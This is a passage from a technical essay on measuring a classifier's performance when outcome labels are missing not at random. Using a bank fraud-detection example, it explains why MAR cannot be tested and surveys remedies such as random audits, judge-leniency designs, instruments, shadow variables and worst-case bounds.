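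The construction replaces each missing label with the fraud rate of labelled cases that have the same features. In case D that rate is 100 / 910 for unflagged payments, so the construction adds 7,390 × 100 / 910 ≈ 812 frauds among the unlabelled ones. Adding the 100 labelled frauds gives the 912 missed frauds in the table.

Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that the general recipe, as originally written, does not always give a MAR result, because its third step takes the replacement from the MNAR model's distribution for all cases, labelled and unlabelled. In Case D, the true fraud rate among all unflagged payments is 2.4%. Applying this rate to the unlabelled ones would add 178 frauds to the 100 with labels. The labels would still be MNAR, because 36% of missed frauds would have a label, compared with 10% of unflagged legitimate payments.

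The replacement therefore has to come from the labelled cases, as it does in the 2008 paper's treatment of a single missing variable. The main conclusion still holds. Morikawa and colleagues cite results from 1997 showing that any observed data on variables with finitely many values have a MAR explanation if the distribution of the complete data is unrestricted.

The bank also cannot test MAR by filling in the missing labels and then comparing labelling rates. If it adds the 812 frauds, the rate will be 11% for both frauds and legitimate payments, because it chose 812 to make the rates equal. Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, warn about this kind of circular check, in which data filled in under an assumption always satisfy that assumption.

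### The Slovenian plebiscite

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate their result with a survey that tried to estimate a figure that later became known. A month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia, its government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home would count as a "no", so the government wanted to know what share of people would turn out and vote "yes". Of the 2,074 respondents, 1,549 gave a definite answer to both questions. The rest answered "don't know" to at least one, and the researchers treated those answers as missing.

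Among people who answered both questions, about 93% intended to attend and vote "yes". In the plebiscite itself, the share was 88.5%. The table gives the estimates from four MNAR models and their shared MAR counterpart.

| What a "don't know" depends on | Log-likelihood | Estimated "yes" share |
|---|---|---|
| The person's true answer to the same question | −2431.06 | 74.1% |
| For both questions, the true answer to one of them | −2431.06 | 76.4% |
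| For both questions, the true answer to the other one | −2431.06 | 81.9% |
| The person's true answer to the other question | −2431.06 | 86.7% |
| MAR counterpart of all four | −2431.06 | 89.2% |

All five models reproduce the survey's counts perfectly, but their estimates range from 74.1% to 89.2%. The confidence intervals do not reflect this disagreement, because each one measures only sampling error and assumes that its model is right. The interval for the first model runs from 65.7% to 82.6% and the one for the fourth from 85.1% to 88.4%, so they do not overlap.

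The survey also shows how an analyst might wrongly reject MAR because one model that satisfies it fits badly. The simplest model, in which "don't know" answers are MCAR, fits the data poorly (log-likelihood −2495.29), so an analyst might discard its estimate that 89.2% would answer "yes". But the more flexible MAR model fits perfectly and gives the same estimate.

Molenberghs and colleagues conclude that a MAR model was a sensible choice for the main analysis because its estimate was close to the result of the vote. That is reasonable for this survey, but the researchers could check the estimate only because the vote took place. Before the vote, the 2,074 answers gave no reason to prefer 89.2% to 74.1%. The result is also weak evidence about card fraud, where people have different reasons for reporting or not reporting an outcome.

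### When several variables have missing values

Mohan and Pearl accept that MAR in Rubin's sense is untestable, but they prove that a stricter form of MAR can be tested if and only if more than one variable has missing values. In the stricter form, missingness may depend only on variables that are recorded for every case. Rubin's definition also lets missingness depend on a variable that is missing for some cases, as long as that variable is recorded for the case concerned.

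The two definitions of missing at random (MAR) lead to different conclusions about the plebiscite survey. Every question had some missing answers, so under the stricter definition MAR would amount to missing completely at random, which the data contradict. Under Rubin's definition, the MAR model fits the data perfectly.

Suppose the bank tests the stricter definition by also asking merchants whether goods were delivered, and only some reply. Of 1,000 unflagged payments with identical records and a merchant's reply, 100 were for goods that did not arrive, and the bank has fraud labels for 60 of those. It has labels for 72 of the other 900, whose goods did arrive. If labelling depended only on the complete records, these shares should be about equal. They are 60% and 8%, so the bank can reject MAR in the stricter sense.

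This suggests that undelivered goods prompt customers to call and that the bank should take delivery into account. But it does not show whether fraud also affects labelling among payments with the same delivery status, which the bank could check only if it had the missing fraud labels. Equal shares would not have confirmed MAR either. Mohan and Pearl stress that such tests can refute MAR but never verify it.

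*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) extends these tests to more complicated models, including studies that follow people over time. One example has two yes-or-no variables, smoking and bronchitis, both sometimes missing. The model assumes that doctors record smoking at random and then decide whether to test for bronchitis based on what they have recorded. It has seven unknown quantities, while the observed data supply eight independent proportions, so it cannot fit every possible dataset and the data can contradict it.

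Counting unknowns in the same way shows why the bank cannot test MAR. For unflagged payments, MAR has two unknowns, the fraud rate and the labelling rate, and the data supply two independent proportions, so MAR always fits exactly. Nabi and Bhattacharya also note that, in many models, the assumption that a variable does not affect its own missingness is untestable. For the bank, this is the assumption that fraud does not affect whether a payment gets a label.

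### Tests that assume a particular model

An analyst can make MAR testable by assuming more about the data. Berrett and Samworth give an example in which numbers follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero, but only those that are zero or above are recorded. An analyst who knows that the complete data form a bell curve can tell that the negative half is missing. But the same recorded numbers could come from a distribution that has no negative values, with half the data missing completely at random. Without the assumption about the curve's shape, the analyst could not tell which explanation is right.

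A yes-or-no label has no curve whose missing half could give it away, so a test has to rely on assumptions about how the features, the label and the chance of being labelled are related. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A goodness-of-fit test for the logistic propensity score model*, study a common MNAR model with one missing outcome and complete features:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(α + β × r(X) + γ × Y)),

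where r(X) is a chosen set of features. If γ is zero, labels are MAR, and otherwise they are MNAR. To estimate γ, the researchers assume that at least one recorded variable affects the outcome but not the chance of being labelled, and they specify a formula for the outcome among labelled cases.

The model predicts P(R = 1 | X), the share of cases with a label for each combination of features. The test checks whether the actual pattern of labelled and unlabelled cases departs from these predictions more than chance would explain. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 cases, a version of the test that set its threshold by resampling rejected a correct model about 5% of the time, as intended. It rejected incorrect models more often as the sample grew.

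This check is useful to anyone who already plans to use the model, because it can show that the formula is wrong. Passing it does not show that labels are MNAR or that the estimate of γ is right. In case D, 11% of unflagged payments would have a label under both the true explanation and the MAR explanation, so a test based on that share cannot distinguish them. Choosing between them would depend on the extra assumptions.

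Molenberghs and colleagues criticise earlier tests of MAR against a specific MNAR alternative because they are valid only if the alternative model is correct. Even a strong assumption about the data, such as normality, may not be enough to distinguish the mechanisms. Morikawa and colleagues give an example in which an MNAR process and an MCAR process produce identical observed data, although the complete data are normally distributed in both.

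### Tools that assign a category

Some recent software and analysis pipelines nevertheless classify missing data as MCAR, MAR or MNAR. The table shows the results three methods would give for the bank's labels if the flag were the only feature.

| Method | Conclusion in case B (actually MAR) | Conclusion in case D (actually MNAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Little's test | Not MCAR | Not MCAR |
| Regression of missingness on features, with a clear association taken as support for MAR | MAR | MAR |
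| MechDetect, with the missing labels left blank | MNAR | MNAR |

The regression and MechDetect reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and neither distinguishes case B from case D.

#### Regressions and staged pipelines

In *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook*, Baucks, Wiskott and Schmucker (2025) describe a procedure for checking university grade data before estimating course difficulty. It includes Little's test and a logistic regression that uses observed grades to predict which grades are missing. They treat a significant association between observed grades and missingness as support for MAR. Such an association is evidence against MCAR, but an MNAR process can produce it just as easily.

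Sahdra, Yacef and colleagues (2026), in *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data*, use a more elaborate procedure for daily measurements from fitness trackers and questionnaires. It assigns one category to each variable for each person:

1. It tests for MCAR by checking whether missingness is related to low, middle or high values of the variables. If the test does not reject MCAR, the procedure accepts that result only with at least 500 observations, three patterns of missing values and enough cases in each cell.
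2. If the test rejects MCAR, regressions check whether other variables predict the gaps, which counts as a sign of MAR.
3. Two further checks look for signs of MNAR. One is whether at least half of the missing days fall in runs of five or more. The other is whether the values next to gaps are unusually often in the top or bottom tenth.

Checking neighbouring values makes some sense for measurements that change slowly. If someone's stress score is very high on Monday and missing on Tuesday, it was probably high on Tuesday too. But the person may have skipped Tuesday's questionnaire because of Monday's stress, which is on record, so the score could be missing at random (MAR). Long gaps are even weaker evidence that values are missing not at random, because a tracker can stay broken for a week whatever its owner's condition.

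Sahdra and colleagues write that the data alone cannot identify the mechanism, and that separating MAR from MNAR requires knowing why values are missing. Their procedure therefore often returns "Undetermined". Their checks for MNAR would not work for the bank, because a payment has one label and no readings from the day before.

#### MechDetect

Jung and colleagues designed MechDetect to choose between all three categories. To classify the gaps in one column of a table, it trains three sets of classifiers to predict which entries are missing:

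- The "complete" classifiers use every column, including the one with gaps.
- The "shuffled" classifiers use every column too, but try to predict a randomly reordered list of gaps, so they show how well guessing does.
- The "excluded" classifiers use every column except the one with gaps.

MechDetect measures each set's AUROC ten times on different parts of the data. If the complete classifiers do no better than the shuffled ones, it classifies the gaps as MCAR. If they do better than the shuffled ones but no better than the excluded ones, it classifies the gaps as MAR. If they do better than both, the column's own values must help to predict the gaps, so it classifies them as MNAR.

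The logic is sound if the software has the values that are supposed to be missing. Jung and colleagues tested MechDetect on 101 complete datasets, choosing the gaps themselves and giving the classifiers the original values. It identified the right category 89% of the time on average. It was weakest on columns that closely resembled others, because classifiers trained without such a column could infer its values from the remaining ones and make an MNAR process look like MAR.

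They also tried MechDetect without the original values, which is how the bank would have to use it. The complete classifiers' inputs then included the blanks they were supposed to predict, so the task became trivial. Median accuracy was about 0% for MCAR, 65% for MAR and 100% for MNAR. A program that always answered "MNAR" would also get 100% on the MNAR cases, so that figure doesn't show that the method works. Even in case A, where the bank labels a random half of its payments, MechDetect would classify the labels as MNAR, because a blank label predicts a missing label.

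Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs clean data, and say that developers can reasonably expect to have some before deployment, though not necessarily afterwards. Delayed labels can nearly meet this requirement after deployment. If the bank stored the date each label arrived, it could use MechDetect a year later to test whether early labelling depended on the outcome, at least among payments whose outcomes were known by then.

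## What extra information can recover the true performance?

In case D, the bank cannot tell from its records whether its model missed 200 frauds or 912, because both numbers fit the counts equally well. *Model Robustness and Active Learning with Missing-Not-At-Random Outcomes*, by Mishler, Ghassemi and colleagues, describes two remedies: use information from outside the data, or collect new data under a different policy from the original one. The table lists five ways of applying these remedies, roughly in order of how much the bank has to assume.

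| Extra information | What the operator has to assume |
|---|---|
| Random audit | The labels it asks for come back, and they are correct |
| Repeated attempts to get a label | People who never answer differ from late answerers only in a way it can specify |
| Decision-makers of differing leniency | Cases reach them as if at random |
| Instrument | Something that affects labelling is unrelated to the label, and affects labelling in a specified way |
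| Shadow variable | Something related to the label has no further connection with labelling |

### A random audit

An audit sample is a set of cases that the operator chooses at random, with known probability, and then labels. In case D, 7,390 unflagged payments have no label. Suppose the bank draws 500 of them at random, investigates each one until it knows whether it was fraud, and finds 7 frauds. That rate of 1.4% implies about 103 frauds among all 7,390. Adding the 100 missed frauds that customers reported gives 203 missed frauds, so estimated recall is 800 / 1,003 = 0.80.

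With 7 frauds in 500 audited payments, the exact 95% range for the fraud rate is about 0.6% to 2.9%, or 42 to 212 frauds among the unlabelled payments. This gives a recall of about 0.72 to 0.85. With 27 frauds in 2,000 audited payments, the recall range would narrow to about 0.77 to 0.83. Unlike the intervals from customer reports, the audit intervals narrow around the true value as the sample grows.

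Drawing the audit from only the unlabelled payments narrows the range for recall, because the bank counts the 100 reported frauds exactly instead of estimating them. If the bank instead drew 500 from all 8,300 unflagged payments and ignored the customers' reports, it would expect to find 12 frauds in the sample, and the range would be about 0.70 to 0.89.

#### Testing MAR with the audit

The bank can use the same 500 payments to test MAR, which it could not do with its original records. If labels were MAR given the flag, fraud would be as common among the unlabelled unflagged payments as among the labelled ones, where it is 11%. The audit should then have found about 55 frauds. It found 7, a difference far too large to be due to chance, so the bank can reject MAR.

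The bank can also use the audit to estimate the labelling mechanism. Customers reported 100 of about 203 missed frauds, or 49%, while the bank had labels for 10% of the unflagged legitimate payments. If the bank has recorded other features, such as whether the addresses matched, it should compare the two fraud rates among payments with the same features. An audit of 500 will contain too few frauds to do this for many kinds of payment, so the bank could miss a small departure from MAR.

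An audit can also show whether a fall in measured recall is a false alarm. When the bank had 800 caught frauds and 180 reported ones, either customers had started reporting 90% of the missed frauds or the model had started missing many more. The unlabelled payments would contain about 20 frauds in the first case and 180 in the second, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one fraud or about twelve. Customers' behaviour can change again, so the bank needs a new audit each time it wants to rely on the answer.

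#### When audited cases stay unlabelled

An audit loses much of its value if some of the chosen cases never get a label. Suppose the bank phones the 500 cardholders and 400 answer, of whom 4 report a fraud. The other 3 frauds affected people who did not answer. Treating the 400 as a random sample gives a fraud rate of 1.0% and a recall of 0.82, which happens to be close to the truth.

The bank cannot know that its estimate is close. The 100 silent cardholders could include anything from no frauds to 100, so recall could be anywhere from 0.83 down to 0.33, before allowing for sampling error. If only 10 of the 500 stayed silent and the other 490 included all 7 frauds, the lowest possible recall would be 0.70. Reaching the last few cardholders can therefore be a better use of money than enlarging the sample.

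The labels also have to be correct. A cardholder may not remember a small purchase, and the bank can do little about that. An analyst who can see the model's low score may be inclined to agree with it, but the bank can hide the score from the analyst.

### Getting more from a small labelling budget

Most audited payments turn out to be legitimate, so a simple lottery spends nearly all of its labels on cases the model got right. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose a way to find more of the errors without biasing the estimate. Their method has four steps:

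1. Divide the cases into groups (strata), for example by the model's prediction or by the customer's age.
2. Give each group a share of the labelling budget equal to its share of the cases.
3. Within each group, choose cases at random but favour those more likely to be errors, such as cases where the model was uncertain.
4. Give each labelled case a weight that undoes this preference, then average within groups and combine the groups by size.

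If a case was five times as likely to be drawn as it would have been under uniform sampling, it gets one fifth of the weight. This is inverse probability weighting, but the operator sets the probabilities, so it doesn't have to estimate them or assume that labels are missing at random (MAR).

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon tested the method on six datasets by hiding the labels and repeatedly sampling from them. The table shows how many randomly chosen labels were needed to match one label from each method, based on the mean squared error of the estimated error rate.

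| Dataset | Model's error rate | Labels used | Groups only | Favouring likely errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Private dataset | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private dataset | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

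On the private dataset, 500 labels were worth about 3,160 random ones. The gains were much larger on the two datasets with error rates of 1% or less, where operators most need help. On the breast cancer data, favouring likely errors did slightly worse than simple random selection because the model's scores were a poor guide, but adding groups made up for this. On another digits dataset with 80 labels, adding groups made the result worse. Each label was worth 3.44 random ones when only likely errors were favoured, and 2.20 with groups. Some of the smaller differences are within simulation error.

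These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for a new system. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried many combinations of groups and sampling rules and present representative ones, but an operator has to choose a combination before it has any labels. They also estimated the overall error rate, not recall, and assumed that every requested label comes back.

The method works least well for errors the model makes with confidence. If the model scores a new scam as almost certainly safe, the bank will rarely draw those payments, and each one drawn will get a very large weight. The estimate will still be right on average, but it can vary widely from month to month. A bank can limit this variation by giving every payment a reasonable minimum chance of selection. Adaptive methods, which adjust the sampling as labels arrive, did better still on MNIST (10.31 with 100 labels), but they need labels in several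 rounds.

### Asking again

Asking more than once can also provide information about the people who never answer. Suppose the bank emails the customers behind all 7,390 unlabelled payments to ask whether they made the purchase, then sends a second email to everyone who did not reply. The first email brings in 40 reports of fraud and the second 24.

If every victim has the same chance of answering each message, we can calculate that chance from the drop in reports from 40 to 24. The second message brought in 60% as many reports as the first, so 60% of the victims must have been left after the first message and 40% must have answered it. That 40% sent 40 reports, so the unlabelled payments contain 100 frauds and recall is 0.80.

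The bank could instead assume that people who never answer resemble those who answered late. In this example, legitimate customers answer each message 20% of the time, so frauds make up 2.0% of the second set of replies. Applying that rate to the 4,702 payments still without an answer gives an estimated total of about 159 frauds and an estimated recall of 0.755. The true fraud rate among those payments is only 0.8%, because victims were quicker to answer, so few of them are left.

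Both calculations depend on assumptions about people the bank has not heard from. If those who ignored the first message were a fifth less likely to answer the second than victims were to answer the first, the same 40 and 24 reports would mean 160 frauds instead of 100. If another 50 victims never read their email, the bank would still get 40 and 24 reports, and true recall would be 0.76. A third message can expose a wrong assumption about how quickly replies fall off, but further messages can't show how many victims never read their email. The estimate is also sensitive to chance. Four more reports from the second message would raise it from 100 frauds to 133.

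A second attempt is more reliable if it concentrates on a few of the people who did not answer and pursues them much harder. If 100 of the 500 audited cardholders do not answer the phone, the bank can choose 25 of them at random and have staff write, visit or check with the merchant until each case is settled. Each of the 25 then represents four of the 100. This second random sample replaces the assumption about cardholders who do not answer, but each label costs more.

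### Decision-makers who differ in leniency

An audit cannot recover an outcome that never happened, such as whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. But if a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and the releases made by more lenient judges provide labels for some people whom stricter judges would have detained.

Judges can differ greatly in how often they imprison defendants. Leslie describes a 1932 New Jersey study in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to that courtroom, while the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

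#### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It compares a model with human decision-makers without estimating any missing outcomes. Suppose Judge A releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and Judge B releases 700 of another 1,000, of whom 120 fail to return. To find out whether a model would do better than Judge B, an analyst takes these steps:

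1. Start with the most lenient judge. The outcomes of Judge A's 900 released defendants are known.
2. Rank those 900 by the model's risk score.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, which leaves 700, the same number that Judge B released.
4. Count how many of the 700 failed to return, and divide by all 1,000 of Judge A's defendants.
5. Compare the result with Judge B's failure rate.

If 80 of the 700 failed to return, the model's failure rate is 8%, against Judge B's 12%. The comparison is fair even if both judges relied on information that is not in the data, because it uses only observed outcomes.

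However, the comparison is with a particular policy, which detains everyone Judge A detained plus the 200 people the model ranks as riskiest. The model alone might have released some of the people Judge A detained. Suppose it would release 700 people, 40 of whom Judge A detained, and 70 of the other 660 failed to return. The model's failure rate would then be between 7% and 11%, depending on how many of those 40 would have failed to return. That is still lower than Judge B's rate, but it might not be if the model and Judge A disagreed about more people.

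Contraction also cannot evaluate release rates above the most lenient judge's, which is 90% in this example. It gives the share of all defendants who are released and then fail to return, not the model's recall. The result is imprecise if the most lenient judge has few cases.

Comparing judges is reliable only if cases are assigned to them at random. If Judge A works on weekdays and Judge B handles weekend arrests, B's defendants may be riskier, and the model would look better than it is because Judge A's cases were easier. The analyst can compare the two judges' defendants on recorded features such as age and charge. Large differences would rule out random assignment, but similar records would not prove it, because the defendants could differ in ways nobody recorded.

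#### What random assignment can establish

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) works out how much an analyst can learn from such data about everyone, including people whom all the judges might detain. Suppose 180 of Judge A's 900 released defendants failed to return. If the court had released all 1,000, between 18% and 28% would have failed, depending on the 100 who were detained. The same reasoning for Judge B gives 12% to 42%. Because both judges see the same mix of people, the overall failure rate must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 18% and 28%.

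Chen and colleagues also give a formula for a single figure. With two judges, it divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

(0.18 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.30.

But 30% is above the highest possible value of 28%. If the caseloads are large enough to rule out chance, the assumption behind the formula must be false. It requires, roughly, that information the judges see but the data omit creates no link between how defendants behave and how much the judges disagree about them. Here, the 200 people whom only Judge A would release are riskier than average, which is why Judge B detains them. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumption very strong and often implausible.

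The 30% describes those 200 people only if Judge A would release everyone whom Judge B would release, a condition called monotonicity. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which uses the leniency of staff who screen job applicants, partly checks this condition. It finds that a lenient screener raises the chance of an interview to a similar degree in every demographic and educational group. Within a group, a strict screener could still choose an applicant whom a lenient one would reject.

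Chen and colleagues compared the single figure with the range using 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the labels of applicants whom these officers refused, and trained classifiers with each method. The range-based classifiers did better even when the data were generated so that the single-figure assumption was true. They suggest that this is because the single-figure method has to estimate a ratio, which is often difficult, while the range-based method tends to be more stable. Their experiment concerned training a model, but a monitoring estimate that uses the same ratio would have the same weakness.

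### Instruments

The assignment of a judge is an instrument, a variable that affects whether a label is observed but is unrelated to the label itself. An operator can also create an instrument. For example, the bank's app could ask the cardholders of a random half of unflagged payments, "Was this you?" Asking produces more labels but cannot change whether a payment was fraudulent.

Each half of the 8,300 unflagged payments in case D contains about 100 frauds and 4,050 legitimate payments. Suppose the question cuts every payment's chance of staying unlabelled by a fifth, from 50% to 40% for frauds and from 90% to 72% for legitimate payments.

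| | Labelled frauds | All labels | Still unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 50 | 455 | 3,695 |
| Asked | 60 | 1,194 | 2,956 |
| Difference | 10 | 739 | |

The question produced 739 extra labels, of which 10 (1.35%) were frauds. Because it reduced everyone's chance of staying unlabelled by the same factor, the newly labelled payments are a fair sample of those that would otherwise have no label. Applying the 1.35% rate to the 6,651 payments still unlabelled gives 90 more frauds. Together with the 110 labelled frauds, that makes 200, which puts recall at 0.80.

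Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, develop this approach. Their model writes the chance of a missing label as a product, with one factor for the instrument and another for hidden characteristics of the case. In the simplest version, where Z is 1 for payments with the question and 0 for the others, the fraud rate among unlabelled cases is

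(E[RY | Z = 1] − E[RY | Z = 0]) / (P(R = 1 | Z = 1) − P(R = 1 | Z = 0)).

Earlier instrument methods restrict how much labelled and unlabelled outcomes can differ. This one leaves that open and restricts the labelling process instead.

#### What the bank cannot check

The bank knows that which payments it asks about is unrelated to fraud, because it chose them at random. It can also see that asking the question produces more labels. But it cannot tell whether the question is equally effective at producing labels for victims and for everyone else, because many labels in both groups are still missing.

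That assumption is doubtful, because someone who sees an unfamiliar charge has more reason to respond than someone who sees a charge for their own groceries. If the question halved the chance that a fraud stayed unlabelled but cut that chance by only a fifth for legitimate payments, the same calculation would give 345 missed frauds and a recall of 0.70.

The estimate also needs far more data than an audit does. It uses the difference between 60 and 50 frauds, which has a standard error of about 10, as large as the difference. With a hundred times as many payments, the difference would be about 1,000 with a standard error of about 100. A bank that can investigate 500 payments properly would learn more from doing so than from this estimate.

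#### An HIV survey in Botswana

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to a household survey of 4,997 adults in Mochudi, Botswana. HIV results were missing for 952 of them, mostly because they refused the test. The organisers had assigned interviewers at random, so the researchers used interviewers' gender, age and experience as instruments. These traits could affect whether someone agreed to a test, but not whether that person had HIV.

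Among people with results, 21.4% had HIV. The estimate was 38.4% for people without results (95% interval 33.1% to 43.7%) and 24.7% for all adults (18.6% to 30.8%). These intervals are hard to reconcile because people without results are only 19% of the sample. An uncertainty of five points either way in their estimate should add about one point to the uncertainty in the overall estimate, but the overall interval extends six points either way. One of the intervals is probably wrong, so the precision of the 38.4% estimate is doubtful.

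The overall estimate is close to the 25.8% in an earlier study, but that figure comes from researchers who also developed instrument methods for missing data. This agreement is weaker evidence than a survey that tested nearly everyone would be.

### Shadow variables

A shadow variable has the opposite pattern to an instrumental variable. It is related to the label, but once the label and the rest of the record are known, it has no connection with whether the label is observed. Bian, Yi and He (2025) point out in *Boosting Prediction with Data Missing Not at Random* that some authors call it a "nonresponse instrumental variable", so the two are easy to confuse.

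Suppose the bank knows whether each payment came from a device that criminals had used before. Payments from these devices are more often fraudulent. The cardholder cannot see the device, so it should not affect whether a victim calls the bank.

| Unflagged payments in case D | Labelled frauds | Labelled legitimate | All payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device linked to earlier fraud | 50 | 40 | 500 |
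| Any other device | 50 | 770 | 7,800 |

Let each labelled fraud stand for u frauds and each labelled legitimate payment for v legitimate ones. If the device does not affect labelling, u and v are the same in both rows, and each row has to add up to its total:

50u + 40v = 500

50u + 770v = 7,800.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 730v = 7,300, so v = 10 and u = 2. The 100 labelled frauds therefore represent 200 frauds, and recall is 0.80. With the flag alone, the bank had too few equations to solve for its unknowns, and the shadow variable supplies the missing equation.

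According to *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015), d'Haultfoeuille studied this idea in 2010 for regression models, without assuming a particular formula for the missingness process. A valid shadow variable is not always enough to recover the true performance. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) explains that a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough for a yes-or-no label, but not for a continuous outcome such as the amount lost.

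#### Why good shadow variables are rare

The device might affect labelling after all. If criminals use known devices for larger purchases, victims will notice those frauds more often. Suppose they report 60% of frauds from known devices and 40% of frauds from other devices. The same equations would then give 164 missed frauds and a recall of 0.83.

Bian and colleagues note that the data alone cannot confirm the conditions for either instruments or shadow variables. However, the data can sometimes contradict those conditions. For example, with three types of device, the bank would have three equations for two unknowns, and there might be no solution that fits all three. Even if a solution did fit, the device might still affect labelling in a way that leaves the equations solvable.

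A valid shadow variable is of little use if it is only weakly related to the label. Suppose such a variable divides the bank's unflagged payments into two halves, one with 110 frauds and the other with 90. The bank would expect 55 labelled frauds in the first half and 45 in the second. If by chance there were 50 in each, the equations would imply that all 8,300 payments were frauds.

Lenders face a more basic difficulty. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. According to the paper, this is inevitable when whoever decides which outcomes are observed uses the same characteristics as the model to predict the same outcome. If anything on file predicts default, the lender would have used it to refuse applicants. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem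 for coma patients, whose outcomes are missing because of the same judgements about recovery that a model is supposed to support.

A lender could look for information it did not have when it decided on the loan, such as a later entry in the applicant's credit bureau file. But being refused a loan can affect how the applicant manages other debts.

#### Using an AI measurement

For chatbots, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using measurements made by an AI system as shadow variables. Only a few users leave a rating, but a language model could read every conversation and record whether the user completed the task. This yes-or-no measurement has too few values to recover a five-point rating exactly, so the method gives a range. The range is narrower when the measurement is more closely related to the rating.

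Among users who would give the same rating, the measurement must still be unrelated to whether they leave one. This condition could fail because users who abandon a long, confusing conversation may be both less likely to leave a rating and more likely to be marked as not having completed the task. The range could then exclude the true answer.

### The cost and ethics of learning at random

Random selection is the best basis for most of these methods, but its drawbacks depend on what the operator randomises. A bank might spend a few thousand dollars on 500 phone calls about past payments and annoy some of its customers. To audit a chatbot's misuse filter, staff have to read unflagged private conversations, so the operator has to weigh the value of the estimate against users' privacy.

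A lender can do the equivalent of an audit by granting loans that it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends $1,000 each to 500 such applicants and 60% default. If it loses $700 on each default and earns $100 on each loan repaid, the experiment costs $190,000. It can also harm borrowers, because a default can damage their credit record for years. In the data that Kozodoi and colleagues used, about 1,300 of the loans granted without a score ended in default. But some applicants get a loan that they can repay and would otherwise have been refused, and what the lender learns may help it to stop refusing similar people.

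The lender can reduce the cost by choosing only applicants just below its threshold, where accepting and refusing have nearly the same value, but it then learns nothing about applicants further below it. It can also offer smaller loans, but repaying $200 is not the same outcome as repaying $1,000.

Withholding a model's output can harm the person it concerns. Corbin and colleagues proposed randomly withholding some alerts that advised doctors to skip laboratory tests with predictable results. A patient without an alert would at worst have an unnecessary blood test, but a patient whose sepsis warning was withheld could die. Withholding sepsis warnings is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether they help, for example if a hospital cannot introduce them on every ward at once and chooses the first wards by lottery. Once there is good evidence that the warnings save lives, a better estimate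 of the model's precision hardly justifies withholding them.

Randomly releasing defendants is even harder to defend, because the people who might be harmed include victims who had no say in the decision. Random detention would lock up people whom a judge was ready to release. Courts can instead use existing differences between judges, and hospitals can ask experts to review cases whose outcomes are hidden. Both methods do less harm than an experiment, but they require assumptions that a random sample would not.

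## What can be reported when the cause of missingness is unknown?

A bank that can neither audit its unlabelled payments nor find a usable instrument can still work out the range of recall values consistent with its data, and how much each extra assumption narrows that range.

### Scoring every missing label both ways

The simplest range needs no assumption about why labels are missing. The bank scores its unlabelled payments twice, once as if the model got them all right and once as if it got them all wrong.

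In case D, the model flagged none of the 7,390 unlabelled payments. If they are all legitimate, the model missed only the 100 frauds that customers reported, and recall is 800 / 900 = 0.889. If they are all frauds, recall is 800 / 8,290 = 0.097. The true recall in case D lies between these two figures, no matter why the labels are missing.

| Metric in case D | Labelled payments only | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Truth |
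|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.889 | 0.097 | 0.889 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.901 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.617 | 0.161 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Precision has a single value because every flagged payment has a label. Dropping the unlabelled payments gives the highest recall and the lowest specificity that the data allow.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them from the law of total probability. For accuracy, with C = 1 when the model is right, the law gives

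E[C] = E[C | R = 1] × P(R = 1) + E[C | R = 0] × P(R = 0).

The bank knows everything here except E[C | R = 0], the accuracy on unlabelled payments, which must lie between 0 and 1. In case D, overall accuracy is therefore between 0.161 and 0.900. The width of this range, 0.739, is the share of payments without a label, so ten times as many payments would not narrow it if the same share lacked labels. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that, except in special cases, surveys with non-response cannot give an exact answer without untestable assumptions, but they can still give bounds.

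The method works for a yes-or-no label because the label has a lowest and a highest value. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the method does not work for outcomes without a limit. A bank therefore could not use it for the average loss per fraud unless it could cap the loss.

Assuming the model was right about every unlabelled case does not always give the highest AUROC. Suppose a model flags scores above 0.5, and a known fraud scores 0.90, a known legitimate payment 0.60, and an unlabelled payment 0.55. If the model was right about the unlabelled payment, that payment is a fraud ranked below a legitimate one, and AUROC is 0.5. If the model was wrong, AUROC is 1. To find the highest and lowest possible AUROC, the bank has to try every cutoff for dividing the unlabelled payments into frauds and legitimate payments, not just the model's own threshold.

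### Are these ranges too wide to use?

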